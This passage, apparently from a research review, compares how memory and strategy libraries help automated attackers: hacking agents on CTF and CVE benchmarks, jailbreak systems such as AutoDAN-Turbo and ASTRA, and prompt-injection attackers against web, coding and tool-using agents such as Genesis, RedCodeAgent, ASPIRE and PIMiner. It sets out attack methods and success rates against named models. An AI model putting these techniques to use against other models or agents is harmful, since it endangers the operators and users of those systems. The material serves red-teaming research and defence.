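The percentages suggest that the test used the 40 CVE-Bench targets. If so, the diagnosis helped the agent succeed on only two more of them. Without the diagnosis, the agent still revised itself using a plain summary of the failed attempt. Testing a version that made equally varied changes without seeing any record of failure would show more clearly whether the gains come from learning or from variety. The results so far are good evidence that revising the scaffold works better than repeating it, and somewhat weaker evidence that the diagnosis is the reason.

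Fan and colleagues allowed the human-designed single-agent systems up to 30 steps per attempt. CyberEvolver's attempts averaged between 22 and 29 steps, so many of them probably ran out. Some of the 13.6 points may therefore come from finding the answer sooner, as with any memory tested under a tight limit.

CyberEvolver also beat six human-designed hacking agents, scoring an average of 14.0 points higher than the strongest of them in each case, though those agents had only four attempts per target. It did better than ACE, the playbook system, in every combination.

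### A rival that mostly wrote tools

When an agent rewrites itself, the changes may not help. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) describes HGM, a method in which a coding agent edits its own program. The edited agents form a family tree, and HGM chooses which to develop further by the share of tests that an agent and all its descendants pass together, because an agent that scores well may produce descendants that never improve.

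On a set of 60 programming tasks, the best agent HGM found solved 56.7%, up from 40% for the original agent. A longer search on 500 tasks produced an agent that solved 40.1% of a separate set not used in the search, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

Fan and colleagues then tried HGM on the zero-day tasks in CVE-Bench, using Kimi-K2.5. The search produced 69 variants and ran 640 attempts, an average of 16 per target. Fifty variants changed the agent's tools, mostly by adding wrappers around programs the agent could already run directly. The wrappers hid the underlying commands behind fixed settings, and when one failed, the agent could no longer see exactly what had gone wrong. Another 10 variants contained no change.

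The best variant solved 20% of the targets in four attempts, the same share that the unchanged agent solved in 16. All the variants together solved 25%, while CyberEvolver solved 37.5%. The last 117 attempts solved no additional targets.

Fan and colleagues blame the lack of structure and the poor feedback. HGM let the model rewrite any file, and the model kept making the most familiar kind of improvement. Thirty of the 40 targets were never solved by any variant, so on most of the benchmark the pass-or-fail results could not distinguish better variants from worse ones.

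This comparison comes from one run with one model in one benchmark setting. Fan and colleagues also cut HGM's limit from 1,000 model calls per task to 30, to match the other hacking agents, and halved its time for each revision. HGM searches for one agent that does well across many tasks, while CyberEvolver can adapt a separate agent to every target. HGM transferred badly to this setting, but the result doesn't show that unrestricted self-rewriting always fails in security.

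### From benchmarks to other targets

All of CyberEvolver's results come from benchmarks in which the agent got a fresh copy of the target and a program checked for success. Such checks can be wrong. An earlier version of CVE-Bench counted some attacks as successful without confirming that they had taken effect, which could have inflated scores by 32.5%. Fan and colleagues used a corrected version and fixed another fault, in which the grader could count a website's own startup changes as a successful attack.

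*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and concludes that CTF-style tests tend to overstate what agents can do against real systems. It also warns that pass-or-fail scores cannot distinguish real ability from adaptation to a particular benchmark, which matters for CyberEvolver because it adapts to each target by design.

Models may also have seen the solutions during training, since many CTF answers and vulnerability reports are public. He and colleagues cite the CTFusion benchmark, whose developers detected 71 cases of memorization and saw success fall by 29% after removing them. Fan and colleagues checked their successful runs for flags submitted without supporting work. The agents had generally inspected the target and revised their approach first, so they were probably not reciting flags, though they may still have remembered parts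 of a published solution. The unchanged agent used the same models and had the same potential advantage, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The gain depends on how often the model fails to begin with. Fan and colleagues list a result in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90% of 34 zero-day tasks on the first attempt. That test used the first version of CVE-Bench, so the score isn't directly comparable. Still, a reflection loop would have few failures to repair on this benchmark with a model that strong.

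Fan and colleagues did not test whether an agent revised for one target does better on another. They explain that existing benchmarks group tasks too broadly to show which ones share the same underlying weakness. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would. Their agents used saved lessons to solve some tasks they had previously failed, but rarely improved on new ones. When Zhao and colleagues removed wrong lessons by keeping only those they had checked by hand, the agents solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks in all five configurations tested. On new tasks, the agents in four of the five configurations did no better than with no lessons at all, because the lessons were still tied to the details of the tasks that had produced them.

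## Strategy libraries in attacks on language models

The lessons that Zhao and colleagues' agents saved rarely helped on new tasks, because they were too specific to the tasks they came from. A strategy library is meant to avoid this by storing general approaches. It needs rules for when to create an entry, how to find the right one, how to revise it, and what to do when it stops working.

### A library built from scratch

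PAIR, the jailbreaking loop from 2023, started each harmful request with an empty history. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) added a strategy library to a loop of the same kind. A separate model builds the library by comparing two scored attempts and describing what the higher-scoring one did differently, so any change that raised the score counts as a strategy. Each entry has a name, a short definition and an example. The model is given the existing names and definitions so that it does not add the same strategy twice.

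The system files each entry under the answer to the weaker of the two attempts. When a target gives a similar answer to a new prompt, the system retrieves the matching entries and prioritizes those that brought the largest improvement. If even the best match brought little improvement, the system gives it to the attacker as an example of what to avoid. The first prompt for any request uses no strategy, because the target has not answered yet.

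With up to 150 attempts per request, AutoDAN-Turbo had an attack success rate of 88.5% on GPT-4-1106-turbo. It averaged 57.7% across eight targets. The next-best method, which used eight human-written strategies, averaged 33.1% with the same total number of iterations.

The best-known result is against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a three-year-old model from November 2023. That model was also an easy target for its time. With a smaller attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.8% of requests against GPT-4-1106-turbo, but on only 3.0% against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1.

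Liu and colleagues had the system build its library first on 50 separate requests and then over five passes through the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They then froze the library and measured success on the same 400 requests. Success fell by less than 4% when they tried requests from other collections, so familiarity with the test requests explains little of the result.

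Building the library could take as many as 300,000 attempts, because it involved five passes with up to 150 attempts at each request. Afterwards, a successful jailbreak took about seven queries on average, compared with 53 for PAIR. The library would save an attacker effort overall only if they used it many times or got it from someone else.

Liu and colleagues also added seven published strategies devised by people. With the larger attacker model, this raised the success rate against GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. With the smaller one, they report a rise from 73.8% to 81.9%, but their main results give that attacker 83.8% without the added strategies, which is higher than the rate with them.

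### Sorting, revising and retiring entries

AutoDAN-Turbo learns from improvements. *ASTRA*, a later jailbreaking system, also keeps its failures (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026). It sorts entries into three groups by the score of the attempt that produced them. Effective entries describe what worked and how to use it, with an example. Promising entries record what held the attempt back and how to improve it, and ineffective entries serve as warnings. For each new request, ASTRA finds the most similar past requests and retrieves entries from all three groups.

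With ten attempts per request, ASTRA succeeded on an average of 80.6% of HarmBench requests across eight targets. The rate was 93.8% on GPT-4o and 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next best method averaged 60.0%. On the small model Llama 3 8B, however, one older method without a library beat ASTRA by 68.0% to 54.5%.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and averaged the results over five targets:

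| Version of ASTRA | Average success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.9% |
| Without ineffective entries | 65.4% |
| Without promising entries | 65.3% |
| With pass-or-fail results in place of scores | 62.1% |
| With raw records in place of written strategies | 61.7% |
| Without effective entries | 58.6% |
| Without retrieval | 48.5% |

Past successes mattered most, but the warnings and partial successes each added more than six percentage points. Performance fell by ten points with raw records, which suggests that writing up a strategy helps, as it did in the Reflexion experiments.

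*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), which attacks web-browsing agents, revises its entries more aggressively. It attaches a score to every strategy. When it retrieves strategies for a new task, a model makes random changes to the low-scoring ones and combines the strengths of the high-scoring ones. In tests with GPT-4o, removing the scores, and therefore the revision, cut the success rate from 53.0% to 35.1%. Storing the target's full response instead of the score brought it back to 50.8%. The attacker apparently needs some evidence of how well each strategy worked, but that evidence doesn't have to be a score.

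### Whether automated judges inflate jailbreak scores

A system that sorts its strategies by score can only be as accurate as the scorer. For jailbreaks, the scorer is nearly always another language model. AutoDAN-Turbo's 88.5% result comes from HarmBench's classifier, which was trained to recognize harmful answers. ASTRA's results come from grading by GPT-4o, a general chat model given grading instructions, and count only answers that got the top mark.

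In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier and three chat models with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's reported jailbreaks that the labellers agreed with, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge found. The classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. The chat models had precisions between 81% and 94%, but recalls between 6% and 65%.

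Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported jailbreaks to real ones. This ratio is 1.17 for the classifier, an overcount of about 17%, and below 1 for all three chat models, an undercount. Dividing AutoDAN-Turbo's 88.5% success rate by 1.17 would lower it to about 76%. The true correction is probably smaller, because such a high success rate leaves few harmless answers for the classifier to misjudge.

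The direction of the error depends on the judge, so Gao's results don't support a general claim that judges inflate jailbreak scores. Chat models are also easy to mislead. When Gao added harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer, each chat model changed its verdict in 57% to 100% of cases.

Repeated attempts also inflate the measured success rate, because an attacker stops as soon as the judge labels an answer a success. The judge that Chao and colleagues chose for PAIR wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers. If those errors were independent, ten harmless answers would produce at least one false success 52% of the time. In practice, a judge seldom misclassifies a plain refusal as a jailbreak, so the errors will be concentrated in borderline answers and the inflation will be lower, though it will still grow with the number of attempts.

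A learning attacker can also adapt to the judge's mistakes. ASTRA uses GPT-4o both to sort its strategies and to measure its final success. A strategy that causes GPT-4o to wrongly rate answers as harmful would therefore enter the library as effective and raise the reported score. AutoDAN-Turbo is less exposed to this problem because it uses one model to guide the attacker and a different one to measure the result.

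Using the same judge for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against human labels and found that their reliability changed with the attack, the target model and the type of content. The effect of a given attack also differed between targets. Two versions of one attacker probably produce more similar answers than two unrelated methods, so comparing ASTRA with versions of itself that lack some parts is likely to be more reliable than comparing it with rivals.

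Even a correctly identified jailbreak may be of little use to an attacker. Liu and colleagues also graded AutoDAN-Turbo with StrongREJECT, which scores how much relevant harmful content an answer contains from 0 to 1. AutoDAN-Turbo still led on this stricter measure, averaging 0.25 over the eight targets, while its best rival averaged 0.13. But if all of its score came from the 57.7% of requests that the classifier counted as successes, those answers would average only 0.43, so many of them must have been vague or incomplete.

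### Libraries for attacks on agents

Attacks on agents are easier to verify, because a program can often check whether the agent took the harmful action. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie et al., 2025) attacks agents that write and run code. An attack succeeds only if the target accepts a risky request and then produces code that carries it out. Scripts verify the result in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), for example by checking whether a protected file still exists.

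RedCodeAgent stores only successful attacks. Each entry contains the scenario, the full record of the attack, the result and a reflection on it. Retrieval favors similar scenarios and short attacks. The agent uses these examples to choose among existing jailbreaking tools and to reword its requests.

RedCodeAgent succeeded within 35 steps on 72.5% of 810 test cases against the coding agent OpenCodeInterpreter, while the same requests without a jailbreak succeeded 55.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues then shuffled the cases and ran RedCodeAgent with and without memory. Memory raised its success rate from 61.2% to 70.3% on OpenCodeInterpreter and from 68.0% to 77.8% on a second coding agent.

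A simple routine that tried the plain request and then four of the jailbreaking tools in turn succeeded on 68.6% of cases. Without memory, RedCodeAgent did worse even though it had the same tools, so its memory may mainly help it choose the right one. The agent easily gathered the experience it needed as it ran. It succeeded on 72.5% of cases when it started with an empty memory, and on 70.9% when Guo and colleagues loaded 36 successful attacks into memory first.

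Genesis attacks agents that act on websites. It alters a page so that the agent performs the right kind of action with the wrong content, such as buying a different stock from the one its user requested. An attack succeeds only if the agent's action exactly matches the one the attacker intended. Zhang and colleagues used 240 tasks for practice and 600 for testing, with ten attempts at each. Against the web agent SeeAct, the success rate was 53.0% with GPT-4o, 44.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.0% with GPT-5. The same model ran both the attacker and the web agent, so the attacker also had a stronger model when the rate fell with GPT-5.

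Without the library, success fell to 29.9% with GPT-4o and 23.9% with Gemini. Starting with an empty library and filling it during the test raised success to 44.5% and 36.1%, respectively. Much of the benefit was available without a practice phase, as in RedCodeAgent.

An attack that works on one agent often fails on another, even when the decisions that led to it were sound. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a system from a team mostly at Google, therefore stores lessons about how to search, such as when to try another route into the agent or when to give up on one. Each lesson records the kind of decision, the circumstances, whether it turned out well, the conclusion and a recommended action. ASPIRE draws these lessons from decisions in earlier runs that clearly advanced or stalled the search.

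Within a run, ASPIRE maps how outside content could travel through the target agent to a harmful action, and it updates this map after every test. If a remembered lesson conflicts with the map, ASPIRE gives the lesson less weight or ignores it, so an outdated lesson can stay in memory without controlling the attack.

Up to 54.1% of ASPIRE's tests succeeded against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with at most 0.7% for three rival methods. This gap exaggerates how much better ASPIRE is at attacking agents, because the two published rivals had to work with fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE chose which harmful outcomes to pursue and wrote the innocent user request that started the agent's work. Its success rate is a share of the tests it chose to run, so it isn't comparable to the share of preset cases that Genesis or RedCodeAgent solved.

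The memory comparison avoids this problem because both versions had the same freedom. Long-term memory raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points across four attacker models in one set of agent environments, and by 7.1 in another. Gains for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 8.5 points. Removing the map reduced success to zero, so the search depended on the map, and memory improved it moderately. Success rates can rise when an attacker exploits the same weakness repeatedly, so the comparison by He and colleagues does not establish that memory helped ASPIRE find more kinds of weakness.

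### PIMiner and its three levels of memory

The most detailed account of how entries change over time comes from Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*. Their system, PIMiner, carries out prompt injections and has memory at three levels:

- **The current case:** earlier attempts at this case, what the target visibly did, whether each attempt worked, and the attacker's analysis. PAIR has this level too.
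- **The current benchmark:** condensed notes from other cases that the system has already attacked in the same benchmark with the same target.
- **The strategy library:** entries that carry over from one benchmark or target to another.

Each library entry is a text file that describes the strategy's general form, gives examples, and lists the target models and tasks it suits and the conditions under which it is known to fail. A router model reads only a summary of each entry and picks the few that fit the new case. This selection shortened the attacker's input by 43% with one attacker model and 61% with another. Success fell by 1.2 points with the first and rose by 7.5 points with the second.

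After PIMiner finishes a benchmark, another model updates the library. If an existing entry explains a successful attack, the model adds the attack as an example. If a strategy worked outside the range of cases stated in its entry, the model widens that range. The model creates a new entry only when no existing one explains a success. When a strategy fails repeatedly, the model narrows its range and records the conditions under which it failed. Strategies that no longer work gradually fall out of use as the router matches them to fewer cases.

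Wang and colleagues built the library from eight training pairs, each matching one of two benchmarks, AgentDojo or IPIArena, with one of four target models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AgentDojo simulates agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and IPIArena covers tool-using, browsing and coding agents. Each pair had 20 practice cases. Querying the targets during training cost about $20, not counting the subscription used to run the attacker.

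They then tested PIMiner on new cases from the same benchmarks, with up to ten attempts at each. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

| Target | Used in training | IPIArena, 21 cases | AgentDojo, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 (76.2%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (61.9%) | 16 (53.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (42.9%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (4.8%) | 1 (3.3%) |

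PIMiner succeeded against Opus 4.5 in one of 21 cases on one benchmark and one of 30 on the other. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are about 0.1% to 24% and 0.1% to 17%. The results show that Opus 4.5 resisted PIMiner far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but there are too few cases to tell whether an attacker of this kind would succeed against Opus 4.5 once in a hundred cases or once in ten.

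To measure the effect of memory, Wang and colleagues froze the library and compared the full attacker with a version that lacked the upper two levels of memory and kept only its history of the current case. Each version had ten attempts per case. The test used IPIArena and four targets that had not been used in training: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1. Memory raised the success rate by 19.8 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or roughly four more cases out of 21 for each target. The library and the benchmark notes each helped alone, and using both helped most.

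This is a good test because the weaker version could still learn from its failures on each case and had the same number of tries. But Wang and colleagues left out Opus 4.5 because so few attacks on it succeeded, so the gain was measured only on targets that the attacker could already beat fairly often.

They also gave PAIR the library, which improved its results in tests with six attacker models from outside the Claude family and GPT-4o-mini as the target. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, successes rose from 3 of 21 cases (0.14) to 11 of 21 (0.52). A difference of eight cases is unlikely to be due to chance, but this is one example chosen from six, and the target is a small, old model.

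### Comparing the gains from memory

The five systems with a direct test of memory report quite different gains:

| System | Targets | Gain from memory, in points | How the test measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | Five chat models | 23.4 | GPT-4o as judge |
| Genesis | A web agent with two models | 23.1 and 21.0 | Exact match with the intended action |
| PIMiner | Agents with four held-out models | 19.8 and 17.8 | The benchmark's own check |
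| RedCodeAgent | Two coding agents | 9.0 and 9.8 | Scripts in a sandbox |
| ASPIRE | Agents in two sets of environments | 6.9 and 7.1 | Rules, plus a check that the injection was the cause |

The two largest gains, from ASTRA and Genesis, are probably overestimates of what a library adds. Both systems save a strategy after every attempt and retrieve strategies for the next one, so they also use the library to learn from earlier failures on the same case. Removing it seems to leave an attacker that makes ten separate attempts. In the other three systems, the version without long-term memory could still react to earlier events in the current case or run. Their gains, about 7 to 20 points, are a better guide to the value of experience from other cases or runs.

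The gain from memory also depends on what else the attacker has. RedCodeAgent starts with a set of ready-made jailbreaking tools, and ASPIRE has its map of the target. PIMiner's attacker has only a general model and its record of the case, so a library can add more.

### Shared weaknesses or better attackers

PIMiner's library came from attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic models, yet it helped against models from Google and DeepSeek. This success on new targets is compatible with two explanations. The models may share weaknesses, since they are trained on similar text and all have to identify which instructions in a document come from the user. The library may also make the attacker more competent in general, for example by keeping it from wasting attempts on approaches that seldom work anywhere.

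A better test would give the same attacker a library learned on the target, a library learned on another model, or none. Genesis comes closest. Zhang and colleagues built a library with each of three models and then used it with the other two:

| Model under test | No library at the start | Library from another model | Library from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 54.7% and 55.3% | 53.0% |
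| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.1% | 38.2% and 41.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 20.8% and 21.5% | 24.0% |

For GPT-4o, a library built with another model worked as well as its own. For GPT-5, the most resistant of the three models, a library built with another model added about two points, which could be chance with 600 tasks, while its own added almost five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strategies capture general weaknesses of web agents. Their figures support that for the weakest model, but give it little support for GPT-5. The results are hard to compare across models because the model under test also ran the attacker, and changing the model may affect how well the attacker uses a library built with another one.

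The AutoDAN-Turbo experiments suggest that a target's vulnerability matters more than whether the strategy library was built against it. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies using Llama 2 7B as the target, then tested it unchanged on other models. With the same attacker, it succeeded on 27.5% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 48.0% against Gemini Pro. The experiment did not include a version without the library, so it does not show how much the strategies contributed to either figure.

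ASTRA's library also worked with other attacker models. Four other models using it had average success rates between 55% and 67% across the five targets, compared with 71.9% for the model that built it. These tests used the same HarmBench requests from which the library was built. ASTRA looks up strategies by the similarity of the request, so a model may have received a strategy that had already worked on the same request. On a separate set of 50 requests, the original attacker's success rate fell only slightly against most targets, which is better evidence that the strategies are general.

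Claude Opus 4.5 is the main counterexample, because a library that helped against four other models hardly worked on it. A developer can apparently remove most of the weaknesses those models share, or make them much harder to exploit. However, PIMiner never trained against a target that resistant, and training against Opus 4.5 itself might have produced different strategies.

Transfer is most valuable against a target that allows few attempts, so first-attempt success is the most relevant measure. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IPIArena, PIMiner succeeded on the first attempt in six of 21 cases and within ten attempts in nine. Human attackers in the competition behind that benchmark had an average first-attempt success rate of 1.0%. But PIMiner had practised on Sonnet 4.5, so its lead over them reflects preparation against a known model rather than transfer to a new one.

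## Experience carried from one hacking task to another

PIMiner's strategy library helped it against language models it had never attacked, but language models resemble one another more than computer systems do. A hospital's booking site and a bank's file server may run different software with unrelated flaws, so breaking into one may teach an agent little that helps with the other.

Researchers use the word "memory" for several aids to hacking agents, only one of which is experience from earlier targets. An agent can keep notes during a long task so it does not lose track of what it has found. Its developers can give it reference material written by people. It can also save lessons from past tasks and read them when it attacks a new target. Many systems combine these aids, so an experiment that switches off "memory" may remove more than one of them.

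### Notes that keep one task on course

PentestGPT, a penetration-testing system from 2024, keeps its notes in a task tree, an outline of what the agent has tried, what it has found and what it should examine next. One session of the model maintains the tree, a second turns the next item into commands, and a third summarizes the output. In the original version, a person ran the commands. The survey of penetration testing by He and colleagues reports that PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 alone.

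The tree describes a single target, so it carries nothing over to the next one. It also did not fully solve the problem it was meant to address, which was the model losing track of the session. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) note in *Big Enough to Break Out* that this was still the most common reason trials failed in the original tests on 13 practice machines.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT v2, which stores the machines, services, passwords and open connections it has found in a database outside the model's context and gives the model only the entries relevant to the current step. With GPT-5.2, adding this database to an otherwise complete system raised the success rate from 77% to 85% on XBOW, a set of 104 web security challenges. The system also took over 12 of 13 practice machines, up from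 11, and four of the five computers on a simulated company network, up from three. The count of practice machines varied by about one between runs, so that gain could be chance. On the network, the agent had to keep passwords from one computer to get into another, and such a database should help most with tasks of this kind.

Lovelace and colleagues tested whether still more notes would help by giving two PentestGPT systems a record of the parts of the target already explored. The record started empty in every trial. The older system ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with a person typing its commands. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 without human help.

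In the tests, the older system used the record on only one machine. It needed an average of 2.4 rounds to succeed with or without the record, but the model's reasoning took nearly three times as long per round with it. The newer system solved all three test machines in every trial, with and without the record. Even without the record, it did not repeat earlier exploration, which is the problem the record was meant to fix. The machines were too easy to show whether such a record helps in a longer attack.

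### Reference material written by people

Peng and colleagues found that reference material misled several of the systems they tested, and even a strong one improved from 83 to 90 without it. In their tests, a knowledge base helped consistently only when it held tested attack scripts for specific, publicly known vulnerabilities.

This may be because, in about 57% of their runs against a known vulnerability, the agents correctly identified it but could not construct a working attack. General descriptions of that kind of flaw would not have helped much in those runs, because the agents already knew what the flaw was.

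### Co-RedTeam's three stores

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from a team mostly at Google, provides the most direct evidence on lessons from past tasks. Its system, also called Co-RedTeam, is a group of agents that share one memory. Some search a program's source code for flaws and criticize each other's findings. Others plan an attack, check each step, run it in an isolated environment and interpret the result.

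Finding a flaw mostly requires recognizing a pattern in code, while exploiting it requires a plan and precise commands. Co-RedTeam therefore has a separate store for each kind of lesson:

- **Vulnerability patterns:** how a flaw first showed itself, what the agents suspected, which test confirmed it, and which clues were misleading.
- **Strategies:** general approaches that worked or failed, written so that they apply to similar flaws in other software.
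- **Technical actions:** individual commands and scripts that worked, and mistakes with their corrections.

A language model extracts new memory entries from each task's plans, logs and evaluations. The agents search the memory as they work, and each search returns the three closest entries.

He and colleagues tested the system on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. BountyBench has separate tasks for finding and exploiting flaws in real software. In CyberGym, the agent has to reproduce known flaws in open-source programs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the success rates were:

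| Benchmark | Complete system | Without memory | Without reference documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 59.1% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| BountyBench, exploiting | 60.0% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| BountyBench, finding | 12.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 22.6% | 30.2% |

On every benchmark, removing the memory reduced performance more than removing the reference documents did, though some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The BountyBench percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a set of 40 tasks. If so, memory would account for eight more exploited flaws and two more discovered ones.

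He and colleagues put a small set of entries from security databases and human experts in the memory at the start, so these results do not isolate the effect of the agents' own experience. The runs in the "without memory" column lacked both that expert knowledge and the agents' lessons.

A separate experiment on CyberGym tested the effects of the expert entries and of learning separately. Four versions of the system worked through the tasks in sequence, and He and colleagues tracked the average success rate over 100 tasks at a time. One version had no memory, one had the expert entries but could not add to them, one started empty and learned as it went, and one started with the expert entries and also learned.

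The expert entries helped early on, but both versions that could not learn soon stopped improving. The two learning versions kept getting better. The one that started empty gradually caught up with the versions that had expert entries, and its gains must have come from its own earlier tasks. He and colleagues show this as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

It is less clear how much the tasks differed from one another. CyberGym takes its 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, or about eight per project. A lesson about how one project organizes its code would help with the next flaw in the same project, and that would count as learning across tasks in this experiment. An attacker moving to an unfamiliar company would not have that advantage.

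### Memory or a stronger model

He and colleagues also ran Co-RedTeam with three different models, so the gain from memory can be set beside the gain from a better model. In percentage points:

| Change | Cybench | BountyBench, exploiting | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 27.5 | 19.4 |
| Adding memory, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.1 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

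Adding memory helped more than moving to the next model generation, but less than moving from a small model to a large one. How much a better model helps also depends on the scaffold. OpenHands, a general coding agent, gained 13.7 points on Cybench when it switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The memory comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not show whether a stronger model would gain as much from memory.

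Gains may be smaller with newer models. Deng and colleagues ran five penetration-testing systems on XBOW and found that the choice of system mattered less as models improved. Success rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the worst system with the newer model slightly beat the best system with the older one. They argue that many design features, such as summaries that make up for a short context window, compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. They expect that agents will still find it difficult to plan and keep track of their findings in long attacks.

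Lovelace and colleagues suspect that planning is the greater limitation. Their newer system solved all three machines, while the older one stalled on two. The model, the scaffold and the degree of autonomy all changed between the systems, so the improvement cannot be credited to the model alone. But in the three stalled trials they reviewed, the agent had already found information that suggested a way forward and did not act on it. In one, it had also forgotten earlier results, although that was not what finally stopped it.

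Three runs with Claude Opus 5 on a harder machine showed a similar pattern. The agent never gained a foothold. It kept dividing the same parts of the target into smaller pieces to examine, though it never repeated a task it had lost track of. Two of the runs ended with no recorded attempt at exploitation. Six unsuccessful runs are too few to settle the matter, and none of these agents had lessons from earlier targets, which might conceivably help an agent decide when to stop exploring and commit to an attack.

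Peng and colleagues put more weight on memory. They compared 13 systems, all running DeepSeek V3.2, and concluded that memory management was a key factor in performance. Poor memory management lowered the results of several multi-agent systems. They also tried other models and found that the leaders on general benchmarks were not always the best at penetration testing. Their finding about memory concerns how well an agent keeps track of a single attack, so experience from past attacks may still help little or not at all.

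### A shared playbook against plain repetition

Fan and colleagues provide the main evidence against transfer. For comparison with CyberEvolver, they adapted ACE, Zhang and colleagues' playbook system, to hacking and ran it in two ways. In one, the agent built up a single playbook as it worked through a whole benchmark, so it could use lessons from earlier targets on later ones. In the other, each target had its own playbook over 16 attempts, so no lessons passed between targets.

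Their main table compares the shared playbook with 16 plain attempts by the simple agent. That is a harsh comparison, because they report the shared playbook's results at four attempts. Against four plain attempts, it did better in six of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in nine and the same in one. These are the averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Shared playbook | Plain, 4 attempts | Playbook per target, 16 attempts | Plain, 16 attempts |
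|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 25% | 25% | 33% | 26% |
| AutoPenBench | 39% | 44% | 48% | 45% |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 16% | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 25% | 27% | 30% | 31% |

On these numbers, sharing lessons across targets was slightly worse than trying again. This evidence against transfer depends partly on how many attempts the shared playbook had, which the paper reports inconsistently. An appendix describes a single pass through each benchmark and lists one run per target. If that is right, the playbook should be compared with one plain attempt, which it beat in 14 of 16 combinations, with an average of 26.1% against 21.4%.

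ACE also kept its own prompts and division of roles, so it differed from the simple agent in more than its playbook. Running ACE with an empty playbook would have shown how much the saved lessons contributed.

Separate playbooks did better. Kimi-K2.5 solved 43.2% of the NYU CTF challenges with them and 34.4% with the shared playbook. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts. With 16 plain attempts, the model solved 39.6%, so the separate playbooks added 3.6 points, or seven of the 192 challenges. Across all 16 combinations, separate playbooks beat 16 plain attempts in ten, tied in three and lost in three. Lessons about a target apparently help with that target, though not always.

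### Why lessons fail to carry over

The most likely reason is that hacking targets vary, as Fan and colleagues describe. Even two flaws of the same type can require different tools and techniques. An attack script often depends on one version of a program or one configuration, so the researchers had CyberEvolver save written guidance that the agent has to adapt, rather than finished scripts as general-purpose tools.

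The variety of AutoPenBench's exercises may also explain why Co-RedTeam's results look better than ACE's. CyberGym's tasks all have the same form, and there are enough of them for an agent to meet similar problems repeatedly. AutoPenBench has only 33 exercises, which range from breaking encryption to intercepting network traffic. Co-RedTeam also retrieves a few entries for the problem at hand, while ACE uses one shared playbook for every target.

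Selective retrieval can also mislead an agent, because a lesson can resemble the new task without being useful for it. Suppose an agent once broke into a website through its password-reset page. On the next website, it retrieves that lesson and spends half its steps on the same kind of page, although the real weakness is in the file upload. Mismatched reference material misled Peng and colleagues' systems in much this way.

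Other lessons are wrong from the start. The simple agent usually failed on zero-day CVE-Bench, so an agent learning there would learn mostly from failures. Zhao and colleagues' agents often misread their failures even on household and shopping tasks. In a shared memory, such an error can affect every later target.

A correct lesson can also go out of date when someone updates the software. Specific entries, such as a file's location, are the most useful while they are accurate, but they go out of date soonest. General strategies last longer but leave more of the work to the agent. Benchmarks don't measure this problem because their targets never change.

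Reading even harmless notes uses up some of an agent's limited turns. In an early version of the newer system that Lovelace and colleagues tested, the agent that carried out the commands could consult the notes during a task. In one case, it used so many turns consulting them that it ran out one step before gaining full control of the machine.

### When the model already knows the answer

Public solutions make all these results harder to interpret. Lovelace and colleagues note that all three of their main test machines have published walkthroughs, so solving one does not prove that the agent worked out the solution. The CTFusion study detected memorized answers by running the same agent on an old benchmark and in live competitions.

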